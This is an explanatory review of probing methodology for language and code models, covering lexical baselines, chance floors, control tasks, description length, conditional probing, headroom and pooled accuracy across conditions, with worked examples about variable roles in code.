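# Lexical baselines and chance floors in probing studies of code and language models

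## What a probe measures and what it is compared with

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal states. The property may be a word's part of speech, the emotion in a description, or what a variable does when a program runs. The internal states are long lists of numbers without labels, and training a classifier on them is an easy way to find out whether they carry information about the property. When the classifier does well, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property.

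The same score can come from simpler sources. A word next to the probed position or the vocabulary of the whole text may indicate the answer, or one answer may be correct nearly all the time. To measure how high a score these sources can produce alone, researchers train a lexical baseline, a classifier that uses the same labels and data split as the probe but takes only simple features of the text as input.

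### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The line `total += x` might become the three tokens `total`, `+=` and `x`. The model looks up a vector for each token, the input embedding, which depends on the token alone and not on its neighbours. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the revision as a sum. Leaving out some normalisation steps, each layer computes

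new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward block transforms each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Since each layer adds to the old vector, traces of the original token can persist far up the stack, which matters for everything that follows.

In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at `total` in `total += x` therefore contains nothing about the `+= x` that follows. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limit in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* by training separate probes at a variable's own occurrence and at an extra mention of the variable inserted after the statement. They then checked how often each probe scored a program higher than an edited version in which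 the variable no longer behaved in the same way. Across five models, the probes at the original occurrence ranked 49.5 to 59.4 percent of the pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50, while those at the inserted mention ranked 85.6 to 92.0 percent correctly. A low score can therefore result simply from probing too early in the line.

### Training and testing a linear probe

*INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) describes the usual procedure for probing models of source code. The researcher runs labelled code snippets through the model and stores the hidden states, then trains a linear classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The model's weights stay frozen, and the classifier never receives the text of the snippets.

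For a yes-or-no property the classifier is typically a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ converts w · h + b into p, the predicted probability of "yes", which lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the average loss small. The loss is −log p for an item labelled "yes" and −log(1 − p) for an item labelled "no". Most implementations add a penalty on large weights. With the usual cut-off, the probe answers "yes" when p is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when w · h + b is at least zero.

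Karmakar and Robbes prefer a linear probe because a more complex one might learn the task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the vectors. The same concern also led to control tasks.

A probe must be tested on items it was not trained on. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 70 percent of the items for training and 30 percent for testing, and averages over five random seeds. A purely random split can put near-copies of one text in both the training and test sets. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about who wrote a text, therefore holds out whole groups of texts from the same source. Vasson and colleagues likewise keep copied source files together.

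Probing is about a decade old. The earliest examples in Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), are two studies from 2015 that predicted linguistic properties from fixed word vectors. Studies of translation models, sentence vectors and image models followed within three years. In 2021, Karmakar and Robbes published what they describe as the first dedicated probing study of source-code models.

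### Surface form and semantics

The surface form of a program is its characters and tokens in their order. Its semantics is what it does when run. Two short Python loops show how the two can come apart:

```python
total = 0
for x in (4, 1, 7):
    total += x

count = 0
for x in (4, 1, 7):
    count += 2
```

The variable `total` takes the values 4, 5 and 12, which can't be predicted without the inputs, while `count` takes the values 2, 4 and 6 whatever the inputs are. Sajaniemi (2002), in *Visualizing Roles of Variables to Novice Programmers*, called this kind of difference a difference in role, which he defined by the sequence of values a variable takes and its relation to other variables. In his terms, `total` is a gatherer, which accumulates the effect of individual values, and `count` is a stepper, which moves through a predictable succession.

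A reader can often get the roles right without following the execution. The names are nearly enough. The table of roles in Sajaniemi, *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables*, gives "sum" as the example name for a gatherer and "count" for a stepper. The sign `+=` shows that a variable changes, and the word `for` suggests that it changes repeatedly. Both cues rule out a constant, but they are the same in the two loops, so they don't distinguish a gatherer from a stepper. Only the stepper has a digit after `+=`, so the rule "a digit means stepper" works perfectly for this pair and requires no understanding of what a loop does.

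The rule fails on other code. Vasson and colleagues show a numerical integration routine with the lines `x += step` and `sum += step * dy`. Both have names on the right-hand side, yet `x` is a stepper and `sum` a gatherer, because `step` stays fixed in the loop while `dy` changes with every pass. A reader has to trace where the values come from to tell the two roles apart. Whether a probe's success reflects anything like that tracing, or only the names and digits, depends on how often simple rules work in the test data.

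### Three other sources of a high score

Local tokens are the most obvious alternative. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. The hidden state contains the identity of the current word, and most words belong mainly to one category, so the probe can identify the word and return its usual category. A probe for steppers could do the same with the name `count`. Two baselines test for this. A token-window baseline receives only the k tokens around, or before, the probed position. An embedding-layer readout probes the model's input embeddings, before any layer has mixed in context, so at a single position it can use only the token itself. Vasson and colleagues also train a classifier on the variable's name alone, split into overlapping strings of two to five characters.

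Word statistics of the whole program are harder to notice. Programs that compute averages tend to contain both gatherers and words such as `mean` and `len`, so a classifier could learn the association without locating the variable. The matching baseline is a whole-program n-gram model, which counts runs of n consecutive tokens or characters over the whole program, or over the part that the language model has processed so far. Researchers usually give less weight to n-grams that occur in many texts (TF-IDF) and fit a logistic regression to the result. *Represented but misread* uses runs of two to four characters and of one or two words. It adds a classifier on 14 surface statistics, such as text length and punctuation, and a probe on the average of all the input embeddings. This probe is closer to a whole-program baseline than to a local one, because averaging discards word order but keeps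 some information about every word.

A baseline is informative only if it has access to the same text as the probe. In one comparison, Vasson and colleagues end the baseline's input at the token where they read the hidden state. They also report baselines with windows on both sides of the variable, but warn against comparing these directly with a probe, because the windows can include code that the model has not yet processed.

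When one label is much more common than the others, a classifier can score high without reading its input. Each of the eleven roles that Vasson and colleagues study is absent from most variables in their corpus, so a classifier that always answers "no" reaches 95.5 percent accuracy. Karmakar and Robbes point to an earlier code-probing task, on whether a variable is declared, in which always giving the same answer scores 90 percent. A probe's score should therefore be compared with the chance floor, the best score obtainable without reading the individual item. The floor may take into account the item's condition (the group of test items it belongs to, such as one language or one source) and either the class priors in that condition (the proportion of items with each label) or the available answer options. For accuracy within one condition, the chance floor is the share of the most common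 label. It takes more care to compute when priors differ between conditions.

The best score among a declared set of lexical baselines is the text floor. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority answer and a classifier on the question text, and reports the distance to the stronger of the two. How much the choice matters is plain from *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion classification:

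| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF classifier on the text | 54.6 |
| Best probe, layer 11 | 63.6 |

The probe scores 53.6 points above chance and 9.0 points above the text classifier. The run with shuffled labels stays near chance, which is reassuring about the procedure. It can't show whether the words explain the probe's score, however, because shuffling also breaks the link between the words and the labels. Whether 9.0 points is a large gain depends on the headroom, which is how much room the full text leaves above the floor.

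### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends partly on the metric. Suppose that a test set holds 200 variables, 20 of them gatherers and 180 steppers, and that a probe gives these answers:

| | Probe answers "gatherer" | Probe answers "stepper" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gatherers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
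| True steppers | 18 | 162 | 180 |

The probe's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, is (12 + 162) / 200, or 87 percent. A classifier that always answers "stepper" is more accurate, at 180 / 200, or 90 percent.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each true class. The probe correctly classifies 12 of the 20 gatherers (60 percent) and 162 of the 180 steppers (90 percent), which averages to 75 percent. Always answering "stepper" gets 0 percent of the gatherers and 100 percent of the steppers right, which averages to 50 percent. By this measure, the probe does better than that constant answer, which gets no advantage from the class imbalance.

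AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the probe's scores before any cut-off turns them into answers. It is the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

If two gatherers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three steppers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gatherer scores higher in five of the six gatherer-stepper pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If every item gets the same score, every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the researcher's choice of cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing layers and models. However, a probe can rank items well and still misclassify many of them at the chosen cut-off.

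Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't correct for how well a classifier can do from the words in the text alone. If every gatherer in the data, and no other variable, is called `total`, a classifier that sees only variable names will score 100 percent on both.

### Decodable, computed, used

Papers on probing tend to conflate three claims about a property. The first is that the property can be decoded, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden states of new items. The second is that the model computed the property, meaning that its layers derived information that simple features of the text do not already supply. The third is that the model uses the property to produce its output.

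Decodability requires little more than a score above the chance floor. A probe that only equals a lexical baseline still supports it, since the hidden state then carries the property, as the text does. For the claim about computation, the relevant comparison is the text floor. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning until one knows how well a declared set of simple inputs predicts the property, and that a score at or below that level does not by itself show that the model's states add anything. The inputs need to be declared because a probe that beats a weak baseline may still lose to a better one.

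Comparing a probe with baselines does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The model may well rely on the name `count` when it continues the program, even if that name alone is enough to predict the stepper label. Later layers may also not use the information that lets a probe beat every baseline. To test for use, researchers have to change the hidden states or the connections between them and check whether the output changes.

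*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) compares what a probe can decode with what the model uses, in small two-layer models that learn to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could decode the nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on harder versions of the task. Removing the corresponding directions from the hidden states did not lower accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one. Further interventions suggested that the decoded directions help to steer attention, so it is safe to conclude only that the model can do without them in the place where the probe found them.

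Larger models differ in whether the information a probe can decode also influences their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that two Llama models score relatively well on both decoding and causal influence, whereas in Qwen3 14B the relation is often decodable but the directions only weakly control the model's word predictions. Results from the older experiments in Belinkov's review are also mixed. In a 2018 experiment, adjusting a language model's states with the help of a probe for grammatical number improved its performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In a 2021 experiment, researchers removed properties such as part of speech from the states and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not reliably cause a large loss in the model's performance.

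## What theory says a probe score can show

A language model computes its hidden states from its input, so by the data-processing inequality, a hidden state cannot contain more information about a label than the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this limit to argue that researchers would learn nothing about a model from a perfect probe. Researchers have proposed several methods meant to make probing results more meaningful, and these differ in which explanations of a high score they exclude.

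### Why the presence of information is a weak finding

Pimentel and colleagues measure information in bits. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about a label Y before one has seen anything. It is 1 bit for a label with two equally common values and less if one value dominates. H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R, and the difference between the two is the mutual information:

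I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

If X is a text and R stands for the hidden states that a model computes from it, the data-processing inequality is

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X)

Hidden states contain as much information about a label as the text does if no two texts produce the same states. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the text from the states. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because there are countably many texts but uncountably many possible vectors, though they ignore the limited precision of real computers. The assumption has little to do with how good a model is. A table that assigns a different random vector to each text would also satisfy it, and those vectors would contain as much information about any label as the best model's hidden states.

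If a program's inputs appear in its text, the hidden states for a loop containing `total += x` include, in the information-theoretic sense, every value that `total` takes, because the states determine the text and the text determines the values. A probe with enough capacity and training data could learn to reconstruct the code and run it. A perfect score from that probe would show only that the program determines the values.

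Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds structure in the states, and they recommend using the most accurate probe available, because its average loss in bits gives the tightest lower bound on the information:

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − average loss of the probe

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from multilingual BERT, whose vectors depend on the whole sentence, and from fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, since one could recover the word from them. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the estimates that contradict the theory to limited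 training data.

So real probes measure how much a limited classifier can extract from the states, which may be far less than the mutual information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise. One chooses a family V of classifiers, for example all linear ones, and defines the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

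H_V(Y | R) = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | R) over all f in V

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here f(Y | R) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without any input. If V contains every function, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase the usable information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate this with an encrypted document. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but a reader without the key can't use that information. Decryption makes it usable, and the layers of a model may do the same for a probe. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

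Measuring usable information is a sensible goal for probing, but each score then depends on the classifier as well as the hidden states. A classifier given only the words may still reach the same score.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn arbitrary labels. Their control task keeps the texts and the set of labels but assigns each distinct word a label at random. The word keeps this label wherever it occurs. Since the labels have no connection to the language, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang then compute

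selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested part-of-speech probes with 45 possible tags on the first contextual layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
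| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it also learns most of the random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer and that the probe uses it to predict labels.

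Like shuffled labels, however, random labels destroy the pattern that makes a lexical shortcut work. Suppose a data set has 1,000 variable names. The half that contain `count` are steppers, and the rest are gatherers. A linear probe that finds a direction for "contains `count`" scores 100 percent. In the control task each name has its own random role, so that direction is useless and the probe must memorise the names one by one. If it gets 60 percent right, its selectivity is 40 points, which is high. Yet a classifier that sees only the name's characters would also score 100 percent on the real task. High selectivity shows that the real labels follow a pattern the probe can learn without memorising each name, but that pattern may be entirely in the names.

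Low selectivity is not always a bad sign either. Pimentel and colleagues note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

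Researchers can also design a control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position, so the shortcut still works, but breaks the link between each label and its state. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

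The equivalent for code would be to shuffle roles among variables with the same name. This works for one shortcut at a time, but controlling for several at once would soon leave nothing to shuffle, because few variables share a name, neighbouring tokens and program vocabulary. Braun (2026) requires both a task with random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the texts as controls in *Excess Separability*, a study of whether probes can detect that a model has trained on benchmark questions.

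### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. With a probe, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to that label. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

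In the simpler of the two methods that Voita and Titov propose, the online code, Alice and Bob train identical probes as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at full price. Both then train a probe on these labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

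where pᵢ is the probe after i blocks. Imagine two sets of 1,000 yes-or-no labels. On both, the probe eventually assigns probability 0.9 to each correct label, which costs about 0.15 bits per label. If it reaches this level after 10 labels, the message takes about 160 bits. If it needs 500 labels and is no better than a coin toss until then, the message takes about 576. The final accuracy may be the same, but the first set of labels has a pattern that is much easier to learn. The alternative method, the variational code, charges directly for the probe's weights, and in the experiments it led to the same conclusions.

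Accuracy and description length disagree on ELMo's input layer. A probe there scored 96.3 percent on random labels and 93.7 percent on real parts of speech, so by accuracy the layer appears to represent the random labels better. Description length reverses the ranking, since the random labels took 267 kilobits under the variational code and the real ones took 163. Across ten probe settings, accuracy wrongly favored the random labels in eight, while description length never did.

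A short description length makes it unlikely that a probe's score comes from the probe's capacity or from a large number of training examples. It is not evidence against a lexical shortcut, and may even favour one. The rule that a digit after `+=` means stepper takes few examples to learn and few weights to store, so its description is very short. Description lengths therefore need a lexical baseline just as accuracies do. Voita and Titov's results include one for part of speech, since the input layer represents each word without its context. The description length falls from 163 kilobits at that layer to 85 at the first contextual layer.

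### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues show that subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's, the obvious way to account for the words, can hide a real contribution from the hidden state. Suppose a test set of 100 variables has equal numbers of gatherers and steppers. The names reveal the roles of 80 variables and give no hint about the other 20, while the hidden state reveals the roles of only those 20. If both classifiers guess when they have no information, the name classifier gets 90 percent right and the probe 60 percent. Subtraction gives −30 points, although the hidden state supplies the information the names lack.

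Conditional probing gives the baseline features to both classifiers:

gain = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is a measure of performance, B is the baseline representation, and the brackets mean that the classifier receives both vectors joined end to end. A vector of zeros takes the place of the hidden state in the second term. In the example the joint classifier scores 100 percent and the baseline 90, so the gain is 10 points. If performance is the negative of the average loss, the gain estimates the usable information that R adds to B:

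I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Pimentel and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited classifiers and a baseline computable from the hidden state. Under those assumptions, subtracting the baseline's score gives the same answer as conditioning on the baseline. The two answers differ when the probe can't recover the word from the state.

Hewitt and colleagues used the model's own input embeddings as the baseline. With subtraction, the advantage of ELMo's two contextual layers in predicting coarse part-of-speech tags fell from 0.20 bits in the first to 0.16 in the second. With conditioning, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so much of the apparent decline came from losing information about the word itself. In the twelve-layer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information not available from the embeddings also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. Conditioning did not change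 the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

A positive gain shows that the classifier could not have extracted everything from B, but the gain may still come from other words. An embedding of the current token doesn't encode its neighbours, so a gain over it may come from a digit two tokens later. Even with richer lexical features in B, the gain depends on the type of classifier. A linear classifier can only add up the effects of separate features. If the label depends on a combination of two tokens, a hidden state that encodes the combination will produce a gain, even though a slightly stronger classifier would have found the combination from the text alone.

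### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A conditional gain of 0.10 is large if the text leaves only 0.12 to be gained and small if it leaves 0.50. Garg therefore places the probe's score between two reference points. For numerical targets the scale is explained variance, or R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. The researcher declares some restricted information O, such as the variable's name, which is part of the full input X. Then

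floor = 1 − E[Var(Y | O)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y)

where E denotes an average over items. Var(Y | O) is the variance of the target among items that are identical as far as O is concerned. If O settles the target, no variance remains and the floor is 1. If O is irrelevant, all of it remains and the floor is 0. The ceiling turns the data-processing inequality into a number, since no probe on states computed from X can exceed it on the full population of items. The floor, on the other hand, is a threshold for evidence and not a minimum, so a probe can easily score below it.

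The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores 0.85 with a ceiling of 1, and simple features already reach 0.80, then U = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. If simple features reach only 0.50 on another data set, the same probe score gives U = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The probe's gain over simple features is a quarter of the available headroom in the first data set and 70 percent in the second. For categories, Garg uses accuracy in the same formula.

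When headroom is close to zero, a probe cannot show much however good the model is. Garg proves that this can happen in two ways. Suppose that the target is the value of `total` after a loop, O is the number of passes, and the model has to infer the amount Z added on each pass. If the amounts only range from 0.99 to 1.01, the number of passes almost settles the result, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If the amounts vary widely but the program reads them from a file that the model never sees, the text can't reveal them, and the ceiling falls towards the floor. This is weak identification. The corresponding bounds are

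headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(Y)

headroom ≤ M² I(W; Z | O) / (2 Var(Y))

L(O) limits how fast the target can change with Z, M limits how far it can change in total, and W is the part of the input beyond O. The mutual information in the second bound uses natural logarithms. There is therefore almost no headroom if the target barely changes with Z or if W carries almost no information about it.

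### A shift in the data that looks like a worse representation

Garg tested the framework on meta-analysis, a task for which both reference points can be computed exactly. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. Each example contained 32 studies, each with an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects the study's limited sample. The true effects also differed between studies, with a variance τ² that was not in the model's input. The correct weight for a study is 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²), so a model has to infer τ² from the scatter of the estimates.

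Garg trained small transformers, the largest with 794,000 parameters, to predict the overall effect, and then probed them for the logarithm of the total weight:

Y = log Σᵢ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The restricted information was the list of sampling variances, and the full input added the estimates. Garg then changed the data so that the median share of sampling variance in a study's total variance rose from 31 to 71 percent. The results for the largest model were as follows:

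| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Recovered share U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of the available information, even though its raw score fell. The ceiling fell even further than the score because noisier estimates contain less information about τ². The small increase in U is within the variation between the five training runs. Without a ceiling, conditional probing would have wrongly suggested that the representation got worse. In a separate analysis with linear classifiers, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 in both cases.

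A stable U doesn't mean that the model performed well under the shift. Its squared error rose from 3 percent above that of a reference estimator that knows τ² to about twice the reference. Some of this increase was unavoidable, since τ² had become harder to infer. Garg did not compute the lowest error possible without knowing τ², so it is unclear how much was avoidable.

### What can go wrong with estimated reference points

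For real texts, researchers have to estimate the floor by training classifiers. Counts of character sequences from a short name may be enough to reconstruct the name, in which case they contain, in principle, as much information as the input. By the data-processing argument, the theoretical floor then equals the ceiling, leaving no headroom. Garg acknowledges this and treats the floor for published language-model probes as what a fixed set of classifiers can learn from the features using only the probe's training data. This floor measures usable information, which can rise with a better classifier or more examples.

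Errors in the reference points can change the conclusion. In the earlier example, if the true floor is 0.80 but a weak text classifier scores only 0.50, U rises from 0.25 to 0.70 although the model has not changed. Underestimating the ceiling also inflates U. With a floor of 0.80 and an estimated ceiling of 0.90 instead of 1, U doubles to 0.50. In the linear version of the meta-analysis, the ceiling on the original data was estimated at 0.63, while the exact one was 0.82. Measured against the exact ceiling, the linear probe would have recovered about 73 percent of the headroom instead of 95. For published probes whose ceiling is unknown, Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U.

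U is also unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. With a floor of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, probes that score 0.98 and 0.96 have U values of 0.33 and −0.33. In such cases Garg compares the raw scores with the floor's confidence interval. Garg does not compute U when cues from the training data point the opposite way in the test data and push the floor well below chance.

The baseline's own uncertainty is easy to overlook, but once it is included, a small lead over the baseline may no longer be statistically significant. Braun corrected probe results with an estimated baseline, then re-estimated that baseline on different splits of the data. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the random variation Braun was testing the result against. Accounting for this raised the one apparently significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

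### Nested baselines fixed in advance

Even with perfect estimates, researchers must still choose O, and that choice determines what a positive U means. If O is the variable's name, a positive U means that the hidden state adds something beyond the name. If O also includes the surrounding tokens, the comparison tests whether local context explains the score. Garg proposes declaring a sequence of increasingly rich baselines, O₁ ⊂ O₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Oₖ, before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting the result for each. The exact floor cannot fall as the baselines get richer, though estimates of it may.

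For code, the sequence of baselines might begin with the name, add a window of tokens and end with n-gram counts over all the text the model has processed. It should exclude features that require running the program. Otherwise the floor would include the semantics that the probe is supposed to detect, and the probe's margin over the floor would disappear even if the model encoded those semantics.

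In Garg's chemistry example, the conclusion survives a richer baseline. The probes predicted an orbital energy from the hidden states of TabPFN, a model for tabular data that Garg had fine-tuned on molecules. When the baseline used only each molecule's composition and charge, the floor was 0.46 and the probe recovered 86 percent of the headroom. Adding shape, charge separation and other physical properties to the baseline raised the floor to 0.50 and lowered the recovered share to 82 percent. In Garg's re-analysis of a model that plays a board game, however, a richer baseline eliminated one probe's apparent lead.

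Fixing the sequence of baselines in advance stops researchers from choosing a convenient one after seeing the scores, but a probe may still beat the richest baseline because of a feature that all the baselines leave out. Researchers can test that possibility more directly by changing what a program does while leaving most of its text alone.

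## Chance levels and pooled accuracy when class proportions differ

Researchers can compute a chance floor by counting labels, whereas finding a text floor requires training classifiers. In the earlier task on declared variables, the chance floor is 90 percent, so a probe that scores 92 percent makes only a fifth fewer errors than always answering "declared". Troshin and Chirkova derived that task from an existing set of 10,000 Java methods, and Karmakar and Robbes point out that a set this small leaves little room for selecting examples. Karmakar and Robbes started from 8 million methods, which allowed them to balance all their data sets, and they tend to find lower scores.

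Trained classifiers can do worse than always guessing the larger class. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 classifiers designed to detect deceptive statements from their text. They estimate an average accuracy of 74.4 percent when the classes are balanced, 77 percent when the larger class makes up 60 percent of the data, and 83.6 percent when it makes up 90 percent. Accuracy rises with the imbalance, but compared with always guessing the larger class, it goes from about 24 points higher to 17 points higher and then 6 points lower.

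A single majority rate is the right baseline only if the data form a single condition. Test sets for probes often combine several programming languages, sources or models, each with its own class proportions. The majority rate of the whole set can then be far too low a baseline.

### The floor for pooled accuracy

Let w_c be the share of test items that belong to condition c, and π_c(y) the proportion of those items with label y. A classifier that knows only the condition can't distinguish the items within it. If it gives the answer y to all of them, it is right for a proportion π_c(y), and if it mixes several answers at random, it gets an average of their proportions. Its best strategy is therefore the most common label in each condition, which gives the chance floor

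F = Σ_c w_c max_y π_c(y)

The pooled majority rate is the accuracy of the best single answer for all conditions:

M = max_y Σ_c w_c π_c(y)

M is never higher than F. For any label y, π_c(y) is at most the largest proportion in condition c. Multiplying by w_c and adding over conditions gives Σ_c w_c π_c(y) ≤ F for every label, including the most common one overall, for which the sum is M. M equals F only if some label is the most common, or tied for most common, in every condition.

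Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 variables from each of two sources:

| | Gatherers | Steppers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Source B | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The pooled majority rate is 50 percent. A classifier that labels every variable from source A "gatherer" and every variable from source B "stepper" gets 1,800 of 2,000 right, or 90 percent, without using any other information about them.

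A probe may be able to identify a program's source from an import line or a style of comment, since the hidden state can carry traces of both. If it identifies the source correctly only a fraction a of the time, regardless of the variable's role, its expected accuracy is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). At a = 0.95 this is 86 percent, which is 36 points above the majority rate but 4 points below the floor.

With two labels, the formulas show when the majority rate is misleading. If p_c is the proportion of positives in condition c, then

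F = ½ + Σ_c w_c |p_c − ½|

M = ½ + |Σ_c w_c (p_c − ½)|

If two conditions have positive rates on opposite sides of 50 percent, their deviations from 50 percent offset each other in the majority rate M but add up in the floor F. M and F are equal if both rates are on the same side. For example, two equally large conditions with 90 and 60 percent positives have a majority rate and a floor of 75 percent.

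The conditions may also be checkpoints of one model. Class proportions can shift between checkpoints if the model writes much less varied programs early in training, as happened with a model trained on Karel, a small language for steering a robot on a grid.

Researchers have to estimate the class priors, and using the largest observed share overstates the floor when a condition has few items. With ten items and two equally likely labels, the largest share averages 62 percent rather than 50. If every item is its own condition, the formula gives a useless floor of 100 percent. It is safer to choose each condition's answer on the training items and score it on the test items, as with any other classifier, and to fix the conditions before looking at the probe's results.

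### Why balanced metrics do not solve the problem

Balanced accuracy and AUROC remove the advantage of a constant answer, but in the example with two sources they do not reduce the advantage of recognising the source. The classifier that recognises only the source gets 900 of the 1,000 gatherers and 900 of the 1,000 steppers right, so its pooled balanced accuracy is 0.90.

To compute its AUROC, suppose that it gives every variable from source A a score of 0.9 and every variable from source B a score of 0.1. A random gatherer comes from source A with probability 0.9, and a random stepper comes from source B with the same probability:

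| Pair | Probability | Higher score | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherer from A, stepper from B | 0.81 | Gatherer | 0.81 |
| Both from the same source | 0.18 | Tie | 0.09 |
| Gatherer from B, stepper from A | 0.01 | Stepper | 0 |

The total is again 0.90. But within each source, every variable gets the same answer and score, so balanced accuracy and AUROC are both 0.50. The pooled AUROC is high because 82 percent of the pairs compare variables from different sources. Balancing the metric doesn't change this because the pooled classes were already balanced.

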